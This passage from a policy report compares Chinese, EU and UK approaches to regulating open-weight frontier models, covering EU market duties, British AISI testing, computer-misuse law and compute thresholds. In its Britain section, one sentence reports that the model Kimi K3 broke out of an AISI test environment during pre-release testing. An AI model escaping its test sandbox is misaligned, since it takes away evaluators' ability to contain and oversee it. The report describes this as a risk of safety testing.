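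These powers can formally apply to Chinese developers, because the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as placing it on the market. A developer with no European office can therefore have duties under the Act, but collecting a fine from it would be much harder. The Commission has more influence over developers that want to sell paid services to European customers. These include most large American companies and may come to include Z.ai and Moonshot.

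If a developer's licence clearly excludes Europe, the guidelines also shift the duties to whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. This protects European customers, but the new provider may be a small company that knows far less about the model than the original developer does. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would remove only the official download and the commercial services built on it.

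### Britain: testing and warnings

British ministers have relied on existing regulators and on AISI, which has no legal power to make developers hand over a model or delay its release. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but no law on open weights has followed.

AISI's work still reaches developers outside Britain. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and the results gave defenders a few days' notice. The testing also carried risks. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

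The British government also advises organisations to prepare. AISI tells them to strengthen their defences in the months before an equally capable open model appears. The National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in its 2025 assessment of AI and cyber threats, which predicted that AI would further shorten the few days between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would put some of this advice into law by extending security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Such rules help defend against cyberattacks whatever model the attackers use, but they offer little protection against pathogens.

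Some British criminal law could also apply to altered models. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply a program or electronic data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Weights are electronic data, so someone who shared a model altered to attack companies might be guilty. A developer that published a general-purpose model would be much harder to prosecute, because it could point to the many lawful users it had in mind. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, similarly proposed an offence of making or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Because such laws depend on a tool's purpose and the supplier's state of mind, they don't restrict ordinary open release, but police still have to identify the supplier.

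### The three approaches compared

| | China (October 2026 draft) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Training computation, size or ranking; separate entries for hacking tools | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | AISI's choice of what to test |
| Who is bound | Anyone sending listed technology out of China | Developers placing models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Nobody, apart from general criminal law |
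| Before release | Registration now; a licence, usually automatic, if the draft becomes final | Testing, risk reduction and notice to the Commission | Voluntary testing |
| After release | Public weights are outside the controls | Incident reports; the Commission can order withdrawal | Warnings to defenders |

Unlike many American proposals, none of the three singles out models by the developer's nationality. European law treats Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro alike. Whether the Chinese draft applies depends on where the technology comes from, and in ChinaTalk's view a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters abroad. Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, shows why Beijing would care about such moves. Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review.

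Computation is the easiest trigger to check but probably the worst guide to danger. Z.ai used post-training to more than double its model's score at building exploits, without a larger base model. Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ operations marks the point where a model becomes useful to an attacker. China's ranking test comes closer to measuring capability, but it would also cover harmless models that are popular. AISI measures dangerous skills directly, but its findings do not oblige anyone to act. The Commission could use results like AISI's to designate models below its computation threshold.

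The three governments differ most in what they could do about a dangerous Chinese model. China could stop the release, but under its draft rules it would approve most releases automatically. The EU could demand tests and keep the model out of European products, if the developer cared enough about that market to cooperate. The UK could tell hospitals and software companies what to expect, and its main policy is the only one of the three that works as well after the weights are public as before.
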